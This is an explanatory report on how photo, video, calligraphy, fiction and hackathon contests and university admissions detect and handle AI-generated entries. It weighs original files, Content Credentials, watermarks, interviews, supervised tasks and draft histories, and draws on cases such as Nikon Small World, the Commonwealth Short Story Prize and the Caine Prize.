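Xu said he had used AI only to distinguish and visualise features in greyscale images from his microscope, and that it had not generated the video, the cilia or their movement. According to Mill and colleagues, he also said he had "rendered" the regions beneath the cilia, mainly to improve the presentation.

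A watermark would fit that account, because an AI tool could have added one when Xu used it for rendering. The wrong proportions could fit it too, since nuclei invented by AI could be the wrong size even if the cilia were real. But Hirst thought the cilia themselves looked nothing like those of PCD patients. The greyscale recording could have shown which parts the microscope had captured, but by early October neither Xu nor Nikon had released it.

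Nikon initially defended the award, saying Xu had used AI as "a tool for enhancement" and had not generated an image from scratch (Khedkar, 2026, *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*). The contest rules banned "AI generated videos" and let Nikon request the original, but they didn't say how to treat a real recording with AI-generated parts.

After more criticism, Nikon changed the caption to call the video a rendition and began a new review. The open letter, dated 6 October, asked Nikon to release the greyscale recording and explain its decision, whatever the outcome. Pleasantine Mill (2026), in *Please sign and share*, planned to collect signatures and send the letter on 13 October.

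Nikon disqualified the video on 9 October. Nikon Small World said only that the video had broken the rules on generative AI, and that the decision was not a judgment on Xu's reputation or intent. First place went to Nguyen Nam Nhat of Vietnam. Nikon plans to revisit its rules. It has not published the findings of its review, so next year's entrants still can't tell exactly what Xu did wrong.

Mill and colleagues suggest a good distinction for those rules. Entrants could transform what the microscope recorded, for instance by colouring it, but could not generate things it hadn't recorded. An analyst could enforce this by comparing the five top-placed videos with their original recordings, as World Press Photo does with photographs. Nikon has not said whether it examined the greyscale recording before the announcement.

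A specialist could also have helped, perhaps within minutes, since Hirst recognised the problem as soon as he saw the video. Contests with scientific entries could show each likely winner to someone who studies its subject.

### Problems that the public noticed first

Two Chinese contests withdrew prizes in the same week of July 2026. One, in Hohhot, had awarded a prize to a photograph of three sanitation workers resting on a bench. Garbled lettering in the picture revealed that AI had generated it. Viewers also pointed to awkward hands and similar faces, according to Li (2026), in *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*. The organiser, the city's federation of literary and art circles, confirmed that the picture was AI-generated and suspended the contest. It said the case had exposed shortcomings in its oversight and judging standards, Global Times reports.

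The calligraphy in the Dongguan case had won second prize. Online viewers noticed that the characters were unusually uniform and the punctuation marks were identical throughout. A staff member told a Chinese news site that the organisers had confirmed the work was AI-generated and removed it from the list of winners, but Li doesn't say how they confirmed it.

Uniform characters are weak evidence because they could come from long practice. Exact copies of a comma are more suspicious, because two handwritten ones always differ slightly. But the organisers could have avoided relying on such clues by asking each winner for the original sheet of paper. In original calligraphy, the ink soaks into the fibres, and a print would be easy to recognise up close.

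The public was also first to notice an AI image in Hasselblad Masters 2026, a contest run by the camera maker Hasselblad. The company's staff had voted for 70 finalists, and online commenters spotted the AI image in the Street category almost as soon as the finalists were published. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026) reports that Hasselblad investigated and replaced the photographer with another finalist.

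Hasselblad was lucky that the grand jury had not started judging, so the replacement had the same chance as everyone else of winning the €5,000 prize and a camera kit worth over $10,000. A contest that publishes its shortlist a few weeks before the final decision gets free help from thousands of viewers in spotting AI entries. Some of their accusations will be false, so the organiser needs to collect the original files before publishing the shortlist and be ready to defend an honest finalist.

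| Case | What people noticed | Useful check before the award | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon | Wrong proportions and vanishing structures | Original greyscale video | Which structures the microscope recorded |
| Hohhot | Garbled lettering, hands and faces | Raw file or neighbouring frames | That no original photograph existed |
| Dongguan | Identical punctuation | The sheet of paper | That nobody had written it by hand |
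| Hasselblad | Typical signs of AI | Raw files before choosing finalists | That the picture broke the rules |
| Bird Photographer of the Year | Not disclosed | Neighbouring frames as well as the raw file | Whether the camera had recorded the scene |

Original files can also show what kind of rule an entrant broke. The National Wildlife Federation in the United States disqualified the winning owl photograph in its 2026 garden contest but disagreed with photographers about why, according to PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?* (2026). An entrant who combined two photographs can normally produce a raw file for each, while one who generated the owl can't produce a raw file that contains it.

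### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records of how a file was made and edited. They follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Some recent cameras and phones can create them, and so can Adobe Photoshop and several AI image generators.

When a camera with this feature takes a picture, it calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the whole image. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and camera model, then signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the manufacturer. If the photographer later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program can add its own signed record of the edits and link it to the camera's.

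A judge can check all this by loading the file into a free verification tool, which recalculates the hash. If anyone has changed even one pixel without adding a new record, the result won't match the recorded hash. The tool also shows who issued the certificate and lists the recorded steps. The judge should look at where the history begins, because a record that starts with a camera supports the entrant's account, while one that starts with an AI generator contradicts it.

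A missing record doesn't prove whether a picture was made with AI, because most cameras in use can't create one and many programs and websites remove it when they save or resize a picture. A dishonest entrant can also remove it by taking a screenshot. Contests should therefore ask for the original file rather than a copy from social media or a messaging app.

A valid signature can also accompany a false statement about where a picture came from, if the camera signs an image it should not. In 2025 Nikon suspended its image-signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras do this.

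After the certificates were revoked, verification tools could no longer treat honest photographers' signed pictures as trustworthy either. An organiser who finds a revoked certificate should treat it like a missing record and ask for the raw file. Signed pictures also share a weakness with raw files, because a camera will sign a photograph of an AI image on a print or screen.

For now, Content Credentials are most useful as optional evidence. A contest that required them would exclude most photographers, whose cameras don't support them.

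### Watermarks

Some AI tools hide a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, in the picture itself by changing pixels in a pattern that software can recognise but people can't see. Because the watermark is in the pixels, it can survive when a website removes the file's metadata, and it often survives cropping or compression.

Employees of the lens maker Tokina chose the overall winner of its photo contest from twelve monthly winners from 2025. Reddit users argued that the winning image, by the Omani photographer Abu Elias, was AI-generated. PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the image contained a SynthID watermark. Tokina disqualified it for breaking the rules, without saying which, and promised extra checks before future decisions.

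The watermark showed that a Google AI tool had processed the image, but not how much of it the tool had made. A video on Elias's YouTube channel appeared to show the same scene at midday, while the entry showed a sunset. PetaPixel thought it plausible that he had replaced the sky in a real photograph. Many contests ban that too, but it is a different offence from generating the whole picture. The raw file could have shown which had happened.

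Failing to find a watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one, because each watermark covers only certain tools. An entrant can use a generator that doesn't add a watermark, or run an open model on their own computer and turn the watermark off. Heavy editing may also destroy the watermark.

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 entries are AI-generated. Suppose that 60% of those 200 come from tools whose watermarks the organiser can check, and that 80% of those watermarks survive. The scan would then catch 96 AI entries and miss 104. If it flagged no human work, about 12% of the remaining 904 entries would be AI-generated, down from 20%. The scan is inexpensive to run, but the organiser can't tell finalists that a clean result proves their work is human-made.

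A contest that allows some AI editing should ask the entrant about a watermark before acting on it. The watermark may come from a permitted edit, such as using an AI tool to remove dust spots from the sky.

### Laws that require AI companies to mark their output

China, California and the European Union have passed rules on marking AI-generated content. China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a visible or audible label on content that might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata.

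California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. Lawmakers amended it in 2025 to set a start date of 2 August 2026. The companies must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and provide a free tool that checks for them. The law doesn't cover text, so it won't help a short story prize.

The EU's AI Act set the same date for providers to start marking generated content, including text, so that software can recognise it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time, so older tools may not have started marking their output in August 2026.

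These laws should gradually make watermark and metadata checks more useful, and California's free tools could save organisers money. But organisers may have to try several companies' tools on each entry, and the laws can't stop a determined entrant from removing a label or using a generator that doesn't add one. The Dongguan contest awarded its calligraphy prize about ten months after China's rules took effect, yet Li's report mentions only what viewers noticed in the work itself and doesn't mention a label.

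### Phones, film and old cameras

File checks favour people with good equipment and tidy habits. A professional who shoots in raw can send one file, but a teenager who took a single picture on a phone can't supply the seven frames that World Press Photo wants, even if the picture is genuine.

World Press Photo also accepts phone pictures only if they were taken in the standard shooting mode, without high dynamic range (HDR), which combines several exposures. Many phones use HDR automatically, so an entrant could break that rule without noticing. Photographers with older cameras that save only JPEGs must keep more frames than those who shoot raw, and film photographers need a contact sheet as well as scans.

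A news photography contest has good reason to be strict, because readers rely on its winners as evidence of real events. A local or amateur contest can be more flexible. Under LCE Group's *AI-Generated Imagery Verification and Authenticity Policy* (2026), failing to provide original files may affect eligibility but doesn't automatically mean an entrant used AI. LCE Group also allows for metadata lost in ordinary editing, checks whether the remaining details are consistent, and treats AI detector results only as supporting evidence.

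LCE Group sorts entries into "verified authentic", "indeterminate" and "likely AI-generated". The "indeterminate" category is useful because it lets the organisers ask for more evidence without accusing anyone. But under the policy, they request original files only from shortlisted entrants whose pictures look suspicious, which would miss a convincing fake. They can also remove a picture they think is AI-generated without telling the photographer, who may not know there is a decision to appeal.

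A small contest could put this on its entry form:

> Please keep your original file and the pictures you took just before and after it. We will ask every finalist for them and allow seven days to reply. If you used a phone or film, or no longer have some of these files, please tell us what you do have. We will consider other evidence before deciding.

Comparing the files of 20 finalists at half an hour each would take ten hours. Any careful person who can use layers in an editing program could do most of the work, and the organiser would need a forensic specialist only when a file looked wrong.

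The organiser should also state on the form who will see the files and when it will delete them. A raw file can contain the exact location of a rare bird's nest, and neighbouring frames may show people who never agreed to appear in the published picture.

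## Judging people as well as finished work

It can be easier to watch an entrant do something new than to work out from drafts and camera files how they made an earlier piece. In a supervised round, entrants work, explain or perform while the organiser watches, for example in a timed essay or an interview about a story. An organiser can also give less weight to anything an entrant could have produced with AI at home. These changes make most sense when the purpose of a contest is to learn about a person, as in university admissions.

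### What employers lost when proposals stopped being informative

Galdin and Silbert's study of job applications shows what selectors lose when they can no longer learn much from writing. It covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from some 212,000 workers. As a measure of effort, the study used the time each worker took between opening a job post and applying, taken from the platform's click records.

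To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, the researchers had a language model give it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker understood the task, and four concerned general qualities such as clear English. The score was

s = (18 ÷ 28) × (2C + G)

where C is the total for tailoring and G the total for general quality. The fraction keeps the maximum at 18. If a worker had copied more than 96% of the text from another of their own proposals, C became zero. A fully tailored proposal with middling general marks (C = 10, G = 4) scores 15.4, but the same text pasted from an earlier application scores 2.6.

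| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the platform's AI writing tool) |
| Cut in the bid that helps as much as a one-standard-deviation better score | $26 | $15 |
| Do workers who spend longer get better scores? | Yes | Yes without the platform's tool; the reverse with it |
| Do better scores predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |
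| Does more time spent predict a five-star job? | Yes | Yes |

Apart from the number of applications, the "after" figures come from jobs posted from late March 2024.

The last two rows matter most for contests. Workers who spent more time on an application still tended to do better work, but employers could no longer infer that from the proposal. The proposals' scores varied more than before, so AI hadn't made them all look alike, but employers could learn less about the workers from the differences.

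Employers also had little other evidence of workers' ability. Cui and colleagues found that employers turned to workers' job histories, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. About 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the platform.

This helps explain why employers hired the most able workers less often in the simulation mentioned earlier, where proposals carried no information. Price mattered more, and more able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost jobs to cheaper rivals. Average wages fell by 5%.

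These numbers may not apply to contest entries. Most workers spent less than two minutes on a proposal, and a short story contains far more evidence about its writer. The researchers could also see results only for hired workers. But the study suggests that effort can remain informative when the finished text isn't, which is a reason to watch people work.

### Stages that AI cannot complete for an entrant

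Supervised writing is the most direct way to find out whether someone can write. The entrant gets an hour to answer an unseen question, either in a supervised room or on a computer that blocks other programs. An admissions office can mark the result on its own. A literary prize might prefer to compare it with the entry, but a story revised for three months should be much better than a page written in an hour, so a drop in quality proves little. The prize could learn more by giving a shortlisted writer half an hour to rewrite a paragraph of her story from another character's point of view, because that also depends on knowing the characters.

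An interview tests whether entrants understand what they submitted. The best questions are specific to the entry, such as why a character stops speaking halfway through or which scene the writer cut. A grant panel could ask what the applicant would do if the first experiment failed.

General questions are easier to rehearse. *Prehealth applicants and generative AI* (Chuck, 2026) describes applicants to health profession courses using AI to prepare for interviews and get feedback on essays. Practising with a chatbot seems no worse than practising with a teacher, but an interviewer who asks "What inspired you?" may get a polished answer that reveals very little. On a video call, an entrant could also read AI answers from a second screen. Asking her to share her screen and talk through a draft makes that harder, though not impossible.

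A recorded talk, like the one STOC requires from authors, takes less of the organiser's time but doesn't allow follow-up questions. Judges can ask them at a live demonstration, where a digital artist could draw for twenty minutes or a software team could run its program on data that the judges choose.

Some institutions consider work done over a longer period. Pioneer Academics' *AI in College Admissions* (2026) recommends project-based portfolios and mentions colleges that ask for graded class papers. Pioneer runs research programmes for students, so it would benefit if admissions offices valued such projects. A graded paper is useful because the teacher who marked it probably knew the student's other work, but the student may have used AI for that paper too. Portfolios also favour people with the time and support to build them.

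References can provide evidence from someone who has watched the entrant work. In the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, each of three referees wrote a letter and completed a cover sheet. On the cover sheet, they explained how they knew the applicant and whom they were comparing the applicant with, and rated qualities such as the ability to express ideas. Referees can have AI write their letters, so judges may learn more from a five-minute phone call than from a page of praise. A prize for new writers should make references optional, because many beginners have never shown their work to anyone who could vouch for it.

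### How universities have changed admissions

The programme in Isley and colleagues' study overhauled its admissions process in the 2025 cycle after seeing the preliminary results. The researchers don't describe the changes. They also left that year's admission decisions out of their analysis because their findings could have influenced those decisions, so the study can't show whether the new process worked better.

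They do advise universities to decide what they want to learn from essays. Officers at this programme said they paid particular attention to one of the five essays. An office like theirs could ask applicants to write that essay under supervision and drop some of the others.

Duke University stopped scoring application essays, but its admissions officers still read them to understand the applicant as a person. According to Inside Higher Ed, officers used to give essays and standardised test scores one to five points each, as part of a 30-point scale. By early 2024, they gave points only for curriculum strength, academics, recommendations and extracurricular activities. The dean of undergraduate admissions, Christoph Guttentag, told The Duke Chronicle (2024) that the office no longer assumed an essay was "an accurate reflection of the student's actual writing ability".

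Duke's change reduces the reward for polished writing, but it makes the remaining categories count for more. If the six old categories carried five points each, recommendations have gone from a sixth of the total to a quarter. This helps students whose teachers have time to write detailed letters. An unscored essay can also still sway an admissions officer, and its influence is harder to check afterwards than a mark out of five.

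UCAS has changed the format of its personal statement. For 2026 entry, three questions replaced the single long text:

- Why does the applicant want to study this subject?
- How have their studies prepared them for it?
- What else have they done to prepare, and why was it useful?

Each answer must have at least 350 characters, and the total limit is still 4,000. UCAS's *Reforming admissions* gives the aims as helping applicants who get little support and making statements easier to compare. In UCAS's survey of 2022 applicants, 83% said they had found the process stressful.

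AI is not among those reasons, and a chatbot can answer three short questions as easily as one long one. The new format could still help an admissions tutor who interviews applicants, because it draws out specific claims that the tutor can ask about, such as what someone learned from a work placement. UCAS seems unlikely to go much further soon. *Continuity and efficiency are UCAS’ watchwords as it confirms no major changes* (McVitty, 2026) reports that UCAS is keeping the main features of the national process.

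Harvard Kennedy School, which teaches public policy, will require a video from master's applicants who have to submit English test scores, starting with the 2027–2028 admissions cycle (Phan and Saneyoshi, 2026, *Harvard Kennedy School Requires Video Essays for Non-Native English Speakers*). Applicants see a question, get a few seconds to think and record an answer of up to 90 seconds. They can't pause or start again. The questions are conversational, for example about a favourite food.

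The school says it wants a fuller picture of applicants' English. The video used to be optional, but fewer and fewer applicants sent one, and the school sometimes lacked evidence about promising applicants whose test scores understated their ability. A video like this can show that someone speaks English well, but not who wrote their essays. A university could get better evidence of authorship by making the unseen question about something in the application and still allowing only one take.

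Some institutions use older methods. Pioneer Academics reports that Sciences Po in France has reintroduced timed entrance exams and that Bowdoin College in the United States offers live interviews.

### Whether supervised stages choose better people

There is little direct evidence yet that the recent changes select stronger students. Dartmouth, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are among the American universities that again require the SAT or ACT, both supervised tests. Weldon reports in *College Admissions Testing is Returning to Mixed Reactions* that these universities argue scores help them judge readiness and find talented students at underfunded schools. Their argument is about exams, so it doesn't show whether an interview or a 90-second video would help.

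A 2022 review of hiring research by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, correlate at about 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Most of that research predates ChatGPT and none of it concerns literary prizes, but it is a good reason to plan the questions and agree on how to mark the answers.

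A university can also test its own process by keeping separate marks for the home essay and the supervised one, then comparing both with students' first-year grades. The comparison would probably understate how well each mark predicts grades, because the university never sees the grades of applicants it rejected.

### Why many hackathons allow AI

Hackathons already combine a time limit with a live demonstration, so many organisers have found it easier to allow AI than to ban it. MLH's *Rules for your hackathon* suggests having every team present to the whole group instead of using science-fair judging, but only at very small events. MLH also publishes standard rules, which its member events can adopt, edit or ignore.

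McHacks 13, a student hackathon in Montreal, includes the AI policy in MLH's *Spirit of the Competition*. Teams may use AI to complete or generate code and to make images, but the best projects should "ultimately be created by humans". MRUHacks, in Calgary, also welcomes language models but says blindly relying on their output goes against the spirit of the competition. York University in Toronto has a more testable rule for its event, which allows AI tools but requires teams to be able to explain their solution and to acknowledge any AI-generated content in their presentation.

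Rules on earlier work are stricter. SwampHacks XI, a hackathon at the University of Florida, lets teams bring an idea but requires them to write all the code during the event. MRUHacks has a similar rule and also bans teams from publishing their own code as open source beforehand just so that they can use it.

| Rule | Example | What an entrant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools allowed | MLH's wording at McHacks 13 | Let AI do nearly everything |
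| No blind reliance on AI | MRUHacks | Learn just enough to answer simple questions |
| Team must explain its solution | York University | Have AI explain the code before judging |
| All code written at the event | SwampHacks | Bring a detailed plan for AI to turn into code |

The last row matters more as AI coding tools improve. A team can arrive with ten pages of instructions, which arguably count as an idea, and have working software within an hour or two. An organiser who wants to see what teams can do from scratch could announce a compulsory feature at the opening ceremony.

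A commit history can help to expose code written before the event. It is a log of the changes that programmers save as they work, with dates and names. McHacks may choose new winners if a team's code repository isn't public, and a public repository normally includes this log. A history that starts on Friday evening and grows throughout the weekend supports the team's claim that it wrote the code during the event. A single huge change on Sunday morning is worth asking about, but it could mean that the team forgot to save its work to the repository earlier. Programmers can also change the dates, and the log is weak evidence of who wrote the code because AI tools can save changes too.

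Banning AI would be difficult because many code editors now have it built in and nobody can watch hundreds of laptops all weekend. Many organisers also want students to learn the tools. Organisers can still reward a good choice of problem, a sensible design and a product that works.

A demonstration can mislead judges, for example if the team has written the results into the program in advance. Judges can guard against this by choosing the input themselves and asking the team to show a case where the program fails. They should also question more than one team member. SwampHacks requires only one person from each team to attend the judging, so the judges may meet only the best speaker and learn nothing about what the others did.

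### What interviews cost

Interviewing 25 finalists for 45 minutes each, with two interviewers, takes

25 × 0.75 × 2 = 37.5 person-hours

If each interviewer also spends half an hour reading the story and drafts and 15 minutes writing notes, the total doubles to 75 hours. At £20 an hour, that costs £1,500, or about 19p for each of the 7,806 entries to the 2026 Commonwealth prize.

| Who gets an interview | People | Person-hours |
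|---|---|---|
| Finalists | 25 | 37.5 |
| Longlist | 200 | 300 |
| Every entrant | 7,806 | 11,709 |

Large institutions can go further. Fortune's *Harvard shakes up its MBA admissions* (2012) reports that Harvard Business School interviewed about 2,200 of its roughly 9,060 applicants for about 900 places. Under the assumptions above, those interviews would take 3,300 person-hours, compared with 13,590 for interviewing everyone. The school also started asking for one of its essays only after inviting an applicant to interview, so it had about 2,200 of those essays to read instead of more than 9,000.

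A small prize could save time by using one interviewer and recording the conversation, with the entrant's consent. A second person would then watch the recording only in doubtful cases. Two interviewers are better if the prize has enough people, because one interviewer's dislike of an entrant then has less influence.

The 45 minutes might include five for introductions, fifteen for questions about the story, fifteen for a short writing task and ten for anything the writer wants to add or ask. The call for entries should explain all this, perhaps with a notice like this:

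> If we shortlist your story, we will invite you to a 45-minute conversation about how you wrote it, including a short writing task. We ask every finalist to do this. You can take part by video, and we will not mark you on your accent, confidence or speaking style. Please tell us if a different format would suit you better.

Telling all entrants in advance also makes the conversation less frightening than an interview held after an allegation.

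### Keeping interviews fair

Interviewers will learn who the entrants are, but the judges don't need to, because they can finish scoring the anonymous entries before the interviews start. Two people who aren't judges then interview the finalists and tell the office whether anything needs a closer look. The interviewers shouldn't change the scores, because a charming writer could then overtake a better one. Admissions offices have less anonymity to protect, since they usually already know applicants' names and schools.

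Fluent speakers have an advantage in interviews, and some excellent writers talk about their work badly. Interviewers can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand what a good answer should contain and ignoring how smoothly the entrant delivers it. A prize for work in translation could provide an interpreter. Most fiction prizes have no reason to test spoken English, unlike Harvard Kennedy School, whose students need it.

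A contest also shouldn't interview only people who write in a second language. The international applicants in Isley and colleagues' study used AI more often than domestic ones, but many didn't use it, and many domestic applicants did. Interviewing only one group would put its honest members under suspicion and let dishonest people in the other group avoid the check.

Some disabled entrants would find a live interview much harder than other entrants would. Someone who stammers might prefer to type answers in a live chat, and an autistic writer might do better with the main questions a day ahead. If everyone is offered these options, nobody has to disclose a disability to get them. Sending the main questions ahead makes rehearsal easier, but interviewers can still ask unseen follow-ups about particular passages.

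Travel is the easiest objection to answer, because most interviews can take place by video. If an organiser needs to supervise writing in person, a local library or university may be willing to host the session. The organiser should pay any travel costs in advance, since a promise of repayment doesn't help someone who can't afford the ticket.

### Explaining a work does not prove who made it

A person can study an AI-generated story carefully enough to discuss it well in an interview, and a writer who finished her own story two years ago may have forgotten why she made a particular choice. Suppose that 20 of 25 finalists wrote their own stories and five submitted AI-generated ones. If 95% of the honest writers and 60% of the AI users give convincing interviews, 19 honest writers and three AI users pass. The share of AI users falls from 20% to about 14%, but one of the three people who fail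 is honest.

A short supervised task would catch more AI users but also fail more honest writers. If 95% of the honest writers who passed the interview and 40% of the remaining AI users did well in the task, about 18 honest writers and one AI user would be left, and two honest writers would have failed at some stage. If a prize rewards the story, judges should therefore respond to a poor performance by looking more closely at drafts and notes, not by automatically disqualifying the writer. An admissions office can grade the supervised work as part of the application, because it is looking for people who can do that kind of work themselves.

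How much authorship matters also depends on the contest. If a researcher can defend every step of a proposal that AI drafted, and can adapt the plan when a panel changes the budget, the funder has learned most of what it needs to know about her ability to run the project. A prize for writing a novel should go to someone who wrote one, so a novelist who didn't write her book shouldn't win even if she can explain every sentence.

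## Handling an accusation after the award

Readers examine the winning work once a contest publishes it, so an accusation can come even after careful checks. This happened in 2026 to two short fiction prizes, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the Caine Prize for African Writing. Both examined the accused writers' drafts, cleared the writers and let the awards stand.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

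In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation announced five regional winners from 7,806 entries. Each won £2,500, and the British literary magazine *Granta* published their stories on its website, as it had done for more than a decade. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a little-known Trinidadian writer.

On 18 May, people began claiming online that ChatGPT had written Nazir's story. According to *AI is writing prize winning fiction* (Pangram, 2026), the detector company's own account, one writer pointed to sentences of the form "Not X, not Y, but Z", and another user ran the story through Pangram, which labelled all of it AI-generated. Others then scanned the remaining winners, and the detector also flagged stories by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and Sharon Aruparayil of India. UnHerd gives the three scores as 100%, 100% and 92%. The Foundation later cleared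 all three writers.

Much of the early case against Nazir rested on punctuation and sentence patterns. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) counted about 28 dashes in the 3,385-word story, or one every 120 words, and asked who decides how many are too many. Commenters also cited his online posts praising AI and his publicity photograph, which looked AI-edited. Neither is good evidence that AI wrote the story, since plenty of people who like AI write their own fiction.

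Each shortlisted writer had told the Commonwealth Foundation that they had not used AI, and the Foundation's first statement, on 19 May, said it had "confirmed" this after further consultation. In an interview for The Atlantic's *The ‘Granta’ AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026), its director-general, Razmi Farook, said this meant that the Foundation had asked the winners again and received the same answer. "Confirmed" suggested a check that the Foundation had not yet made. Aruparayil told the magazine that she had used no AI at any stage and had several time-stamped drafts, though she declined to share them with a journalist. Nazir also insisted that he had written his story himself.

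*Granta* had no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said the magazine had shown Nazir's story to the chatbot Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but also pointed to passages that didn't fit that conclusion. A chatbot's answer to this question is very weak evidence, but newspapers quoted Claude's. Rausing acknowledged that the answer might reflect AI bias, and she kept the stories online while the Foundation investigated.

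The Foundation promised a full review on 22 May and finished it a month later. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, Farook (2026) reports that the Foundation held detailed discussions with all five regional winners, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. The Foundation did not use detectors, which she called useful indicators but not conclusive evidence. It was satisfied that the writers had not used AI to write the winning stories.

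DeMicoli told WhosWho.mt (2026) that his evidence included handwritten notes, drafts and his own published writings going back to 2010, some of which he had reused word for word. He also said his accusers had scanned the wrong text. The judges had read his original manuscript, but the published version included rewritten passages and explanations added during editing.

Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that Nazir became the overall winner on 30 June. He said the story came from memories of his childhood in rural Trinidad. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he wrote six or seven drafts, often by dictating to his phone and refining each line before starting the next. He had told a journalist that chronic health conditions kept him from typing at a desk for long.

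By then *Granta* had ended its partnership with the prize (ITWeb Africa, *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*). The magazine probably hadn't waited for the result, because the Foundation was already answering questions about the decision on the day it cleared the writers. Brittle Paper (2026), an African literary site, concluded that a prize can clear its winners without restoring the publishing industry's confidence.

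The Foundation also postponed the opening of the 2027 prize from autumn 2026 to January 2027 to revise its rules and guidance (The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026)). The Foundation has begun discussing detectors with other organisations. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) argues that prizes should at least run software such as Pangram and have human experts investigate any story it flags.

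### The Caine Prize

Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize in October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter". Days later, The Atlantic published Vauhini Vara's article "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". Vara reported that Pangram, an AI detector, had flagged almost the entire story, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). Vara also compared the narrator's personality to a chatbot's. The only part Pangram did not flag was an excerpt from another author's poem. The prize cleared Kundizeza a month later.

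Kundizeza denied using AI and said he had based the characters and setting partly on his own life. He also rejected the suggestion that differences from his earlier work cast doubt on his authorship, arguing in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026) that writers can change style or improve a great deal in five years. That is a fair point, especially for a prize meant to find writers who are still developing.

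The Caine Prize opened its review on 11 October under its interim director, Susi Owusu. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had begun developing the idea in April 2025 and finished the story in June, after a long correspondence with the poet who inspired it. On 11 November, the prize announced that it had found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story and that the award stood.

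The Atlantic defended its article to NPR. It said Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as entirely human, so it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that the software was right about this winner. Kundizeza said he was relieved, but that some people still believed the Pangram score.

The Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied that the writers had not used AI, while the Caine Prize said it had found no evidence that they had. The Caine Prize's wording is easier to defend, because drafts can rarely rule out every use of AI, even when the writer is honest.

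### What drafts and file histories can prove

A Word file normally records when someone created it, when they last saved it and roughly how long it was open for editing. An online document may also keep a version history, which shows when each passage appeared and how it changed. These records can support or contradict a writer's account, but each has gaps.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open | Useful follow-up |
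|---|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | The story developed over time | Whether AI supplied some of the words | Copies emailed to other people at the time |
| Editing time | The file was open for many hours | What the writer was doing during them | A comparison of successive drafts |
| Version history | The order in which passages appeared | Whether the writer retyped AI text | Questions about large additions |
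| Handwritten notes | The writer planned the story | When the writer made the notes, and who turned them into prose | Ideas in the notes that appear in early drafts |
| Writing from before ChatGPT | The writer had those ideas or sentences first | How the writer produced the rest | A search for the original publication |
| Interview | The writer knows the story well | Whether the writer studied it afterwards | Questions about abandoned versions |

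Dated records are stronger evidence when someone other than the writer holds them. Anyone can change the clock on their own computer, but altering a message in a friend's inbox is much harder. Kundizeza's correspondence with the poet and his dealings with the magazine are useful evidence because the other people involved could check their own records.

Recorded editing time can overstate or understate how long a writer worked. The Caine Prize did not explain how the investigator reached "up to 27 hours", but adding up the totals for several drafts can count the same work twice. If a writer spends 10 hours on one file, copies it and works on the copy for another 7, the files may show 10 and 17 hours, which add up to 27 although the writer worked for only 17. Recorded time also leaves out anything written by hand or on a phone.

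Dictation can make an honest writer's version history look suspicious. Someone who works the way Nazir describes may paste a finished paragraph from a phone into a document, and the history would show it appearing all at once. An examiner who didn't ask about dictation might think the paragraph came from a chatbot.

A dishonest entrant could ask AI to produce rough versions of a finished story and save them as drafts. Real drafts tend to be messier, with abandoned scenes and characters whose names changed. A forger could imitate those too, but would also have to make the drafts match emails, notes and file dates. Comparing these records is therefore much more useful than checking any one alone.

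Suppose an organiser in an imaginary contest thinks there is an 80% chance that a flagged story is AI-generated, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 90% of honest writers and 10% of AI users could supply convincing drafts, then seeing such drafts changes the odds to

4 × (10 ÷ 90) = 0.44

which is a probability of about 31%. The result depends heavily on how easily AI users could fake the drafts.

| AI users who could supply convincing drafts | Chance that the story is AI-generated after the organiser sees them |
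|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 45% | 67% |

Nobody has measured these shares, so reasonable people can disagree about the same drafts. A forensic examination makes it harder to get fakes past the organiser.

Neither prize published enough for outsiders to judge how hard its checks were to fool. The Commonwealth Foundation did not say who examined the drafts, what each writer supplied or how sure it had to be. The Caine Prize gave more detail, but its statement did not name the forensic investigator, describe what changed between the four drafts or explain why Pangram might have been wrong.

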